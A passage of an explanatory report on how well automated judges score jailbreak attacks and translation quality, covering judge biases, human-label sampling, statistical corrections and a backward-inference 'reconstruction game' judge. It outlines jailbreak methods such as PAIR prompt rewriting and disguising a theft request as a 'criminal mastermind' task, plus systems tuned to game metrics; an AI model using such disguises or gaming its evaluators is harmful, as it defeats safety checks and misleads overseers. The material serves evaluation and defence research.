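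Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 of the 128 compliant answers as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. Two other small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, also labelled most compliant answers as evasions. Across all eight graders, reported compliance on Qwen's answers ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The share of answers that weren't refusals varied much less in relative terms, from 38% to 61%.

The rubric probably contributed to this. It describes an evasive answer as one that turns to fiction, a general overview or disclaimers without giving harmful details. Some jailbreaks produce harmful details in those forms, and the small judges seem to have reacted to the form. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The judges that avoided the failure either were larger or reasoned before giving a verdict, but Bin Safi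 did not test whether asking the small ones to reason would help.

Four volunteers who didn't know the study's hypotheses labelled samples of the answers and found even more compliance than the reference did. When weighted to represent all 900 answers, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from the reference on the same items. The 95% interval for Gemma runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so even its lower end is far above zero. The interval is wide partly because only 18 sampled answers represented the 644 that the reference had called refusals, so each stood for about 36 answers.

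### Counting the labels in each class

Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals this failure without human labels. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 720 of Gemma's answers as refusals and 180 as evasions, but none as compliance or gibberish. The missing compliance label is not apparent from the 78% agreement alone.

A zero could also mean that the attacks failed, so Bin Safi compares judges on the same answers. The comparison flags a judge that uses a label no more than a third as often as the judge with the second-highest count for that label. It covers only labels that other judges use for at least 10% of the answers. On Gemma's answers, the second-highest compliance count was 164, so the threshold was about 55. Llama-3.1-8B (0), Gemma-2-9B (8) and Qwen3-8B (51) fell below it, while Llama-3.3-70B (67) did not.

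Using the second-highest count prevents a single judge that reports compliance too often from setting the threshold. The small model allam-2-7b reported compliance in 435 of Qwen's answers. A threshold of one third of that count, 145, would have mistakenly flagged Llama-3.3-70B, which reported 110. The revised rule also leaves out any judge whose agreement with the reference is no better than always choosing the most common label, and this excluded allam-2-7b as well.

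The check is easy enough to run every time the judge changes. It would also have caught Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave nearly every research proposal the same score in Zhang and Yang's experiment. But it doesn't work when successes are rare. On a fourth set of answers, from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, no judge reported compliance more than 8.6% of the time, so the rule did not apply, even though Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 2 of the 41 answers that the reference labeled compliant. If a chatbot keeps getting safer, successes on its benchmark will eventually become too rare for the check to work.

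Class counts also can't reveal mistakes that cancel out or mistakes that all the judges share. If a judge only answers yes or no, its count of "yes" is the attack success rate, so comparing counts shows that two judges disagree but not which is right.

### How much agreement to expect

People sometimes label the same answer differently, so a judge can't be expected to match them perfectly. The rate at which people agree with each other is a useful comparison for a judge, but not a strict upper limit. For jailbreaks, that rate is usually high. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label 700 randomly drawn answers, and they agreed on 93.4%. Three language models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1%. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three annotators gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations, and the judge matched the majority on 98. A judge can agree with the majority more often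 than the annotators agree with each other because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes.

These figures probably include many clear refusals. Agreement falls when the answers are harder to judge or the labels are finer. Bin Safi's volunteers chose among six labels. Two of them agreed on 85% of the Qwen answers they had both read (kappa 0.80) and 79% of the Gemma answers (kappa 0.70).

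Agreement was much lower on a different task. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments. Two people labelled the same 30 answers, with a kappa of only 0.395 between them. A GPT-4o judge's kappas with the two people on those answers were 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that most of the judge's errors come from ambiguous cases near the boundary rather than a systematic fault.

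That may be true, but 30 answers are too few to establish it. A rough 95% interval for the human kappa is about 0.06 to 0.73, so people might agree with each other much better or much worse than with the judge.

Even if the two kappas matched exactly, the judge could still be biased. Suppose two people disagree on 10 of 100 answers, and each counts 5 of those 10 as successful attacks. They report the same attack success rate. If a judge also disagrees with one of them on 10 answers but counts all 10 as successful attacks, its rate is 10 points higher than that person's, with the same raw agreement. Anyone comparing a judge with people should therefore check the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

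Who provides the labels also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used an open Qwen model to score the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary on four qualities. Depending on the quality, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. A model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed much better with the experts but hardly better with the crowdworkers.

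Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the others' ratings, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on the article being summarised and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary. The experts' ratings did distinguish between systems, which is what a benchmark needs. Checking whether the crowdworkers' labels separated the systems would have exposed this problem, but checking how well two annotators agree would not.

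Narayanan's case concerns summaries, and the two panels also followed different procedures. For instance, the experts saw one another's scores before their second round. Nobody has run the same test on jailbreak labels, and safety experts and crowdworkers may not differ as sharply. Still, researchers who publish an agreement figure should report who the annotators were and what instructions they had. The audit's labellers judged whether a model had tried to comply, while StrongREJECT's labellers judged how much an answer would help an attacker. That difference may explain some of the disagreement between StrongREJECT and the audit.

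### Sampling answers for a new check

Suppose the company that tests its chatbot each season wants to check its autumn score. The judge flagged 660 of the chatbot's 3,000 replies, or 22%. People label random samples of 300 flagged replies and 300 that the judge passed.

| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labelled | Real successes among those labelled | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 528 |
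| Passed | 2,340 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 117 |
| Total | 3,000 | 600 | | 645 (21.5%) |

Labelling only the flagged replies would have given a rate of 17.6%. Labelling both flagged and unflagged replies gives an estimate of 21.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 24%. The company also learns that the judge catches about 82% of real successes and wrongly flags nearly 6% of failures. It has to weight each group by its share of all replies, because pooling the 600 labels without weights would give a rate of 42.5%.

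The passed group needs a large sample because even a low miss rate there can add up to many successful jailbreaks. If people find no successful jailbreaks in 300 passed replies, the company can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. If they find none in 18, the miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

The sample should also cover each attack and each version of the chatbot, since judges' error rates differ between them. This becomes expensive. Four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, so 600 labels would leave only 30 for each. The audit had at least 105 labels per combination, which is enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about 10 points. A company with a smaller budget could concentrate on the comparisons it plans to publish. Confidence intervals should account for the similarity between answers when an attack produces many answers to the same request.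 Bin Safi did this for several results by resampling whole requests instead of single answers.

Annotators should see the request and the reply, but not the judge's verdict or the name of the model. Mixing some of spring's saved replies, undated, into the autumn batch lets the same people apply one standard to both seasons. The company should write down how to label predictable borderline cases before labelling starts. Bin Safi had to decide afterwards how to label a reply that explains how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Counting such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's share of non-refusals by 8.9 points but barely changed its compliance rate.

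Two people should label each reply independently, and a third can settle their disagreements. Rechecking only the replies where the judge and the first annotator disagree saves money, but with yes-or-no labels it can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rechecks the replies where both made the same mistake. Also rechecking a random sample of the replies where they agree reduces that bias.

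Bin Safi's instructions allowed about 75 minutes for 100 replies. At that pace, two people could each label all 600 replies in seven and a half hours.

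## Machine translation metrics: yearly tests on new human ratings, and how many are needed

The company's 600 labelled replies measure how its judge performed in one autumn. Machine translation researchers run a similar check every year on a much larger scale. People rate the output of the latest translation systems for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and the organisers use these ratings to test automatic metrics, the field's term for judges. New ratings have exposed faults in the metrics that old ones could not have shown. Because new ratings are expensive, statisticians have worked out how much human labelling a judge can replace.

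### How the yearly test works

Research groups and companies translate documents they haven't seen before. People rate the translations, and the metrics score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair.

For 14 of the pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the translation from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). For the other two pairs, which used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also sorted the errors by type, and a formula generally took off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. To save effort, raters scored only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently.

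One ranking of the metrics measures how closely their scores match human judgments of which of two systems is better. For each pair of systems, the organisers run one significance test on the human scores and another on the metric's scores, then subtract the difference between the two p-values from 1. If the p-value is 0.02 for the human scores and 0.30 for the metric's, the metric scores 0.72 for that pair. Another ranking counts how often a metric puts different translations of the same text in the same order as people do.

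These are some of the 2025 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations:

| Metric | How it works | Whole systems | Whole systems, without those probably tuned to metrics | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts words and phrases shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares meaning with the reference | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
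| COMET-22 | Trained on earlier human ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on earlier human ratings | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | General language model with a prompt | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

### What the new ratings revealed

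BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts words that match a reference translation, so it gives lower scores to correct translations that use different words. Metrics trained on human ratings from earlier WMT rounds later outperformed it. Testing those metrics fairly required new ratings, because the old ones had become training data.

In 2025, BLEU outperformed COMET-22 and MetricX-25 on both measures. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older kinds of metric did. They suggested several reasons, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, but could not fully explain the result.

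One cause the organisers found was that some teams had tuned their translation systems to score well on particular metrics. When they left out the systems that might have been tuned, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU. Anchors would not have exposed this problem, because COMET-22 is a fixed model and would have given old translations the same scores as before.

GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking whole systems, but on single texts it scored slightly below a control metric that had no access to the original text. A judge that ranks systems well may therefore be unreliable on individual answers.

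Some systems also translated into the wrong language variety or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could find translations that people had scored below 10. For Serbian, a second group of human raters had an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for BLEU. For Egyptian Arabic, Claude 4 had an F1 of 77%, but a control with access only to the original text had 76%. A metric that flagged every translation would probably also get 76%, because so many of them were bad.

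The ratings also show how large a difference in metric scores must be before human ratings are likely to confirm it. In the 2025 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems had an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU. The gap had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that the human ratings also differed significantly in the same direction. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding gaps were 1.5 and 6.1 points on its own scale. Many statistically significant improvements on a metric may therefore be too small for human ratings to confirm.

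### The human ratings changed too

An automatic metric can look much better at finding errors when it is judged against less thorough human raters. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors in translations that WMT's raters had already assessed. The translators found 90% of the errors WMT's raters had marked, but WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Two automatic systems covered 81% to 85% of the errors marked by WMT's raters, but only 33% to 44% of those marked by the translators. Coverage doesn't count false alarms, so marking more text tends to raise it.

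People also disagree with one another about translation errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three rounds of human annotation from WMT's 2023 data. The F1 for marking overlapping stretches of text was 0.51 between two human raters and 0.39 to 0.44 between language models and people. For identifying texts with no errors, the human F1 was only 0.10, partly because the texts were long and raters differed over minor flaws. This low agreement may cause trouble for a task that WMT added in 2026, in which metrics have to identify error-free texts.

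The rating method has changed repeatedly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used six WMT datasets with three kinds of human score: MQM in 2022, a single overall rating in 2023 and ESA in 2024. The measure for ranking metrics on whole systems also changed in 2024. Until then, a metric got credit just for agreeing with people on which of two systems was better.

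For 2026, WMT adopted contrastive ESA, in which a rater sees several translations of the same document at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) found that this reduced noise and rating time on English-to-Japanese translations from 12 models. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems.

In the same year, 11 of the 21 language pairs in the metrics task were also new, and WMT (2026) replaced references written from scratch with edited machine translations or synthetic ones. The change in references matters most for metrics such as BLEU. In 2025 BLEU's score for ranking systems was 0.15 lower on language pairs with poor references than on those with good ones, while some metrics that don't use references did better on the pairs with poor references.

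A metric that scored 0.77 in 2025 and 0.72 in 2026 has not necessarily become worse, because the two scores would come from different systems, languages, references and rating methods. Readers can use each year's table to compare that year's metrics, but not to track a metric from one year to the next. To connect the tables, people would have to rate the same translations by both the old and the new method, as NAEP did when it gave an old-style and a new-style test in the same year. Zouhar and colleagues did this for a single language pair.

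### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

New human labels can correct a judge's scores as well as test them. The correction needs two error measures. Sensitivity is another name for the true-positive rate. Specificity is the share of failures that the judge correctly marks as failures, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Reversing the formula for the reported rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

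The invented chatbot's spring judge had a specificity of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.90. For its reported attack success rate of 0.30, the formula gives a corrected rate of 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Unlike the jailbreak audit's correction, the formula also allows for successes that the judge missed.

Epidemiologists developed this correction in the 1970s for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) applies it to language models and calculates how uncertain the corrected rate is.

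Suppose the judge has scored 3,000 replies, and people have labelled a separate random sample of 200, of which 160 are failures and 40 are successes. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 18% to 22%. But it has to estimate specificity from the 160 failures and sensitivity from the 40 successes, which widens the interval to between 13% and 27%. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of replies, the margin of error would shrink only from 6.8 to 6.4 points.

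Dividing by 0.75 also magnifies every error in the numerator, and the divisor is smaller for a worse judge. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.2, the divisor would be 0.2, and a one-point error in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by five points.

Reporting a raw score without the correction can be worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes comparing chatbots, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but at 18 to 27 points wide they could not separate closely matched models.

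### Many judge scores and a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation, which Li's monitoring method uses, instead starts with the automatic judge's average score over many answers, then corrects it using a few answers that people have also rated. Suppose a metric gives 10,000 translations an average of 82. On 200 translations that people have also rated, the metric's average is 80 and the human average is 75. The metric scores these 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 77.

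The method can also give the metric less weight if its scores predict the human ratings poorly. With a weight of zero, the method uses only the human ratings. If the best weight were known, the method could never do worse than those ratings alone, but the weight has to be estimated, which can cause problems with small samples.

When there are many automatic scores and they are given the best weight, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of their correlation with the human scores, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels and one of 0.9 saves about 81%. A metric that is consistently 20 points too high can still save labels, because the correction removes the constant error.

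This is how three methods compare for the chatbot with a true attack success rate of 20%, using the spring judge, 3,000 judge verdicts and 200 random human labels:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered estimation with the best weight | ±4.3 points |

The company would do better to ignore this judge than to correct its score with the formula, but the judge is still somewhat useful for prediction-powered estimation.

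Gao and colleagues (August 2026) tested the method on differences between translation systems. They used six datasets, each with 1,098 to 1,955 texts translated by 11 to 17 systems. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human ratings and 800 with only metric scores, then checked the estimates against the human ratings of the full dataset.

Metric scores alone were unreliable. The 95% intervals from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding the correction measured from human ratings brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU reduced the number of human ratings needed, and MetricX reduced it considerably more.

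To find the most useful metrics, the researchers propose the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. This is the squared correlation between human and metric score differences for each pair of systems, averaged across pairs. A ratio of 0.4 would mean that a metric saves about 40% of the human ratings. The ratio separates metrics better than the measure WMT used in 2024 and 2025. On the 2022 English–German data, it showed significant differences in 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for WMT's measure.

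The two measures also rank the metrics quite differently. The saving ratio depends on how well a metric tracks differences between translations of the same text, so its rankings are closer to those based on single texts. A general language model that ranks whole systems very well may therefore save fewer labels than its place in the WMT table suggests.

The choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of metric. When people rate two systems on different texts, differences in difficulty add noise, which increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. At the upper end, a comparison would need nearly three times as many ratings for the same precision. Gao and colleagues recommend rating both systems on the same texts when possible. They also warn that with few human ratings, the usual significance test can report too many false differences, and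 offer a more cautious test for such cases.

### A limit on the savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proved that when a judge grades a model at least as good as itself, no method that uses the judge to save human labels can cut the number needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and wrongly flags 10 right ones, so half of its flags are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge saves 44% of the labels. If it misses 5 wrong answers and wrongly flags 5 right ones, it saves only 20%.

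More judge verdicts make the judge's average more precise, but only human labels can show how far that average is from the truth.

The theorem requires true scores to be yes-or-no, such as right or wrong, although a slightly weaker result covers judges that give graded scores. The judge must also agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. The limit covers methods whose estimates are correct on average and that don't model how the judge's errors depend on the question. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model it grades.

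For a safety benchmark, the comparison is between the share of safe replies and the judge's agreement with people. The invented chatbot shows what this means for the number of labels. The autumn judge has the same sensitivity as the spring one, 0.90, but a specificity of 0.95. To measure the attack success rate to within 2 points, the company would need roughly this many human labels, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight:

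| | True rate of 20% | True rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1,540 | 460 |
| With the spring judge | 880 | 380 |
| With the autumn judge | 500 | 270 |

The autumn judge becomes less useful as the chatbot gets safer. If the true rate of unsafe replies is 20%, the chatbot replies safely 80% of the time, which is below the judge's 94% agreement with people. The limit therefore doesn't apply, and the judge saves about two thirds of the labels. If the true rate is 5%, the chatbot replies safely 95% of the time, just above the judge's 94.75% agreement, so the limit applies and the saving drops to 41%.

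Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half in experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the chatbot questions from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Skipping the human labels altogether is even riskier. If a model gets everything right that the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge will mark those extra right answers as errors. On yes-or-no questions, the judge will therefore rank such models in the reverse order of their true accuracy. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, the order of the top ten models changed substantially, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

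Lee and colleagues compared their correction with using the same human labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction does better only if the judge is right at least 85.4% of the time and the true rate is not too close to 0 or 1. At 90% accuracy, the true rate must be between about 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between about 6% and 94%. The correction is therefore poorly suited to benchmarks on which few attacks succeed.

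Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes comparing chatbots. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge meets the condition depends on how hard the answers are to judge as well as on the judge itself.

### Why last year's error rates cannot correct this year's scores

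Reusing last year's labels would avoid most of this cost. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the true rate has changed, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. But a new judge version, a new kind of answer or a revised human standard can change those error rates. Using the spring judge's error rates, the company would correct its autumn score from 22% to about 9%, moving it much further from the true rate of 20%.

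Old labels are even less useful for prediction-powered estimation. In spring the judge overstated the true rate of successful attacks by 10 points. If that rate falls to 5% and the judge keeps the same error rates, it will report about 19%. Subtracting the 10 points from spring gives 9%, while the formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give the correct 5%.

Keeping the same judge doesn't guarantee the same error rates either, as COMET-22 shows. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of answers when a feature such as length affects them. This helps if this year's answers include more long replies than last year's, but not if this year's answers cause new kinds of errors.

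Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the old rates no longer hold. With a specificity of 0.85, the judge should flag at least 15% of replies even if every attack fails. If it flags only 12%, the corrected rate is −4%. Reporting this as zero would hide the most likely explanation, that the judge now makes fewer false alarms.

Most changes don't produce an impossible result, and testing for them takes nearly as many labels as measuring the rates again. If people labelled 100 failed attacks in spring and another 100 in autumn, a standard test would detect the rise in specificity from 0.85 to 0.95 only about two times in three.

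## Backward inference: reconstructing the request from the answer

Human labels can correct an attack success rate for a judge's mistakes, but they don't stop the judge from making them. One common mistake is to accept an answer that sounds compliant but is about something else. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without getting caught. The tested model began with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a hack of one's own cryptocurrency wallet. An LLM judge marked the attack as a success.

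Attacks often lead to such answers because they disguise the request, and the model may answer the disguised version instead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, found that one attack tended to turn requests about stealing sensitive information into requests about ordinary theft. In their tests, a widely used GPT-4 judge overstated the attack success rate by 27 percentage points on average.

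In backward inference, a language model reads the answer without the request and infers what request the answer would satisfy. For the cryptocurrency answer, that would be something like "how to investigate a hacked wallet", which is not what the attacker wanted.

### From relevance scores to a jailbreak defence

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) used the idea to measure whether an answer was relevant. A model wrote questions that would fit the answer, and the score was their average similarity to the real question. When people compared a normal answer with a deliberately incomplete one, the answer they preferred got the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 52% when the same model rated relevance from 0 to 10.

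*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses backward inference as a defence. After the chatbot drafts an answer, a second model infers the request behind it. The chatbot then receives the inferred request, and if it refuses that, the user gets a refusal too. In one case, an attacker had disguised a request for a theft plan as a task for a "criminal mastermind". The second model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target", which the chatbot refused.

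The researchers tested the defence on Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, using an attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The defence raised the share of failed attacks from 8% to 94%, but only to 56% when the attacker could practise against it. These figures depend on a lenient judge, since an attack counted as failed unless GPT-4 rated the answer's harmfulness 10 out of 10.

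Bad guesses caused the chatbot to refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored a guess if it made the original answer too improbable. The average quality of answers to ordinary questions fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10 without this filter, and to 6.34 with it.

They also instructed the second model to choose the most harmful request if several were possible. That is sensible for a defence, but a judge that did the same would report too many successful attacks.

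### The semantic reconstruction game

Davis and colleagues developed the idea into a judge in October 2026. Their semantic reconstruction game has four steps:

1. A language model sees only the answer and writes the request that its substance would satisfy. It ignores anything the answer merely repeats, names or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the attack counts as failed and the game ends.
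2. The model sees the real request and the reconstruction, and writes five decoys. These are similar requests that ask for a different action, outcome or piece of information.
3. In five separate calls, the model compares the reconstruction and one decoy with the real request. It picks the one that asks for the same thing, or abstains if neither does. An abstention counts as a win for the decoy.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

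Suppose a magic shop tells its chatbot never to reveal how tricks work, and a customer asks how a magician makes a coin vanish from a closed hand. The chatbot tells the customer to pretend to put the coin in their left hand, keep it hidden in their right, and look at the left hand as they open it.

From this answer alone, the model reconstructs the request "Explain how to make a coin seem to vanish from a closed hand." It then writes five decoys:

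- Explain how to make a coin appear behind someone's ear.
- Explain how to make a playing card vanish.
- Explain how to catch a magician hiding a coin.
- Name some magicians who are famous for coin tricks.
- Explain how to tell a real coin from a fake one.

The reconstruction should win every comparison, since no decoy matches the customer's request. Suppose it wins four and the model abstains once. The reconstruction still has a majority, so the game gives the correct result, that the chatbot broke its rule.

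Other answers to the same customer would go differently:

| The chatbot's answer | Reconstruction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly! To find a vanished coin, look under the sofa cushions." | Explain how to find a lost coin | Failure, because the model abstains in all five comparisons |
| "Sorry, I can't explain how a magician makes a coin vanish from a closed hand." | Empty | Failure, with no comparisons |
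| "It never left the other hand." | Say where a coin is | Failure, although the answer gave the secret away |

The refusal in the second row shows why the first step must ignore repeated content. If the model reconstructed the request from the words of the refusal, the reconstruction would match perfectly and win all five comparisons. The game relies on written instructions to prevent this.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with mechanical safeguards. The researchers trained search agents by rewarding searches from which a model could reconstruct the user's question. An agent could earn that reward by copying the question into its search terms, so the researchers hid the agent's final answer from the model and replaced names in the search terms with general labels. The trained agents' average score on question-answering tests was 0.606 with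 both safeguards and 0.561 with neither. A jailbreak judge can't hide the final answer because it has to grade that answer, and a genuine answer usually repeats some of the request's words.

The decoys affect how strict the game is, even though they should never match the real request. When Davis and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the words in the decoys with words from unrelated decoys, the game generally caught a larger share of successful attacks, by up to 14 percentage points. The false-positive rate rose by at most 2.7 points. A benchmark that uses the game should save its decoys, because a model that writes less similar ones could raise the score on identical answers.

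### What the win rate shows about true success

The game measures whether a model can recover the request from the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the attack worked. Davis and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. It starts with the win rate, q, which is the share of comparisons that the reconstructions win:

r = (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here r is the share of answers whose reconstruction is correct, meaning it asks for the same thing as the real request. A correct reconstruction wins a comparison with probability p₁, and a wrong one with probability p₀, which must be lower. This is the same correction we used for sensitivity and specificity in the previous section, with q as the reported rate.

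The theorem then gives limits for φ, the true attack success rate:

(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r / (1 − α)

The reconstructed request is wrong for at most a share α of successful answers and correct for at most a share β of failed ones.

Suppose the reconstructions win 40% of comparisons, and that they win 90% when correct and 10% when wrong. Then r is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. If α and β were both zero, the true success rate would be exactly 37.5%.

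Now suppose that up to 20% of successful attacks produce answers that do not reveal the request, and up to 5% of failed attacks produce answers that do. Out of 1,000 attacks, 375 answers led to correct reconstructions, so the true success rate is between 0.325 / 0.95 = 0.34 and 0.375 / 0.80 = 0.47. At the lower limit, 342 attacks worked and all of their answers revealed the request, as did the answers from 33 of the 658 failures. At the upper limit, 469 attacks worked, but 94 of their answers did not reveal the request, and neither did any answers from the failures.

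The gaps were less favourable in the researchers' own tests. In two groups of successful answers, an average of 40% and 43% did not reveal the request. In four groups of failed answers, the average share that revealed it ranged from zero to 6%. With the best judge models, correct reconstructions won about 80% of comparisons and wrong ones about 5%. At those rates, if α is 0.42 and β is 0.06, a win rate of 0.40 is compatible with any true success rate from 43% to 80%.

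The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the game's reported attack success rates, because those come from majority votes rather than the win rate. In the worked example, a 40% win rate would give a reported rate of about 38% if the five comparisons were independent, and 40% if they always agreed.

People still have to label which attacks worked before the theorem can be used, since α and β can't be measured otherwise. In the published tests, a language model decided whether each reconstruction was correct, which adds another possible source of error. Like a judge's error rates, the gaps may change with a new chatbot or attack, so they need remeasuring each time.

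### Tests against human labels

Davis and colleagues tested the game with three small open judge models: Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B. They compared it with a plain yes-or-no judge, the StrongREJECT rubric and a list of refusal phrases. They didn't include judges trained specifically for the task, such as HarmBench's.

The first test used 204 human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The answers were split evenly into six categories of 34, three of which were kinds of refusal. Each judge's error was the average distance between its score and the human label of 0 or 1. Averaged over the three judge models, the error on each kind of refusal was at most 0.012 with the game and about 0.30 with the rubric.

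The rubric is better at counting successes than that comparison suggests. It gave many refusals partial scores, but none above the researchers' cut-off of 0.5, so it didn't count any of them as a successful attack. The plain judge had a more serious problem. With Gemma, it marked about 29 of the 102 refusals as successes, compared with one for the game.

The game did worse than the plain judge on the 34 incoherent answers. It marked one to four of them as successes, depending on the judge model, while the plain judge marked none. Garbled text sometimes contained enough of the request for a model to reconstruct it.

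The game's main weakness was missing real successes. Of the 68 answers that people said had fulfilled the request, it identified 74% with Gemma, 50% with Qwen and 39% with Ministral. The rubric identified even fewer, between 10% and 35%.

Thin answers, such as the one about the coin that never left the other hand, don't seem to explain why requests stayed hidden. Half of the 68 answers were substantive, and those hid the request almost as often as the incomplete ones (40% against 43%). Ministral caught slightly fewer of the substantive answers. About two thirds of the game's error on successful attacks came from answers with wrong reconstructions, so reconstruction, the first step, seems to be the main problem.

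Working backwards can be difficult even when the answer is complete. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a question that it would correctly answer. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. When the answers were numbers, the models were much worse at this than at answering questions, but they were slightly better at it when the answers were names or other text. These models are now old, and the task accepted any valid question, whereas the game requires one particular request.

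Some answers also don't contain enough information to recover the request. Working code, for example, may not show what the user wanted it for. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, had to change its instructions for code and agent tasks, asking the model to reconstruct the user's objective instead of the exact question.

### What the game would have reported

The second test used the human-labelled answers from the StrongREJECT and HarmBench projects. Every judge scored the same saved responses, so the published counts show what attack success rate each method would have reported. The ranges cover the three judge models:

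| Method | StrongREJECT answers (people found 21% successful) | HarmBench answers (people found 45% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction game | 19% to 22% | 20% to 36% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 5% to 10% | 9% to 14% |
| Plain yes-or-no judge | 1% to 20% | 1% to 36% |
| List of refusal phrases | 73% | 65% |

On the StrongREJECT answers, the game's success rate was the closest to the human rate with all three judge models, partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It missed 30% to 43% of the successes and wrongly counted 9% to 11% of the failures as successes. About a third of the successes it reported were false. With two of the three models, it slightly overstated the success rate, although Davis and colleagues describe the game as deliberately conservative.

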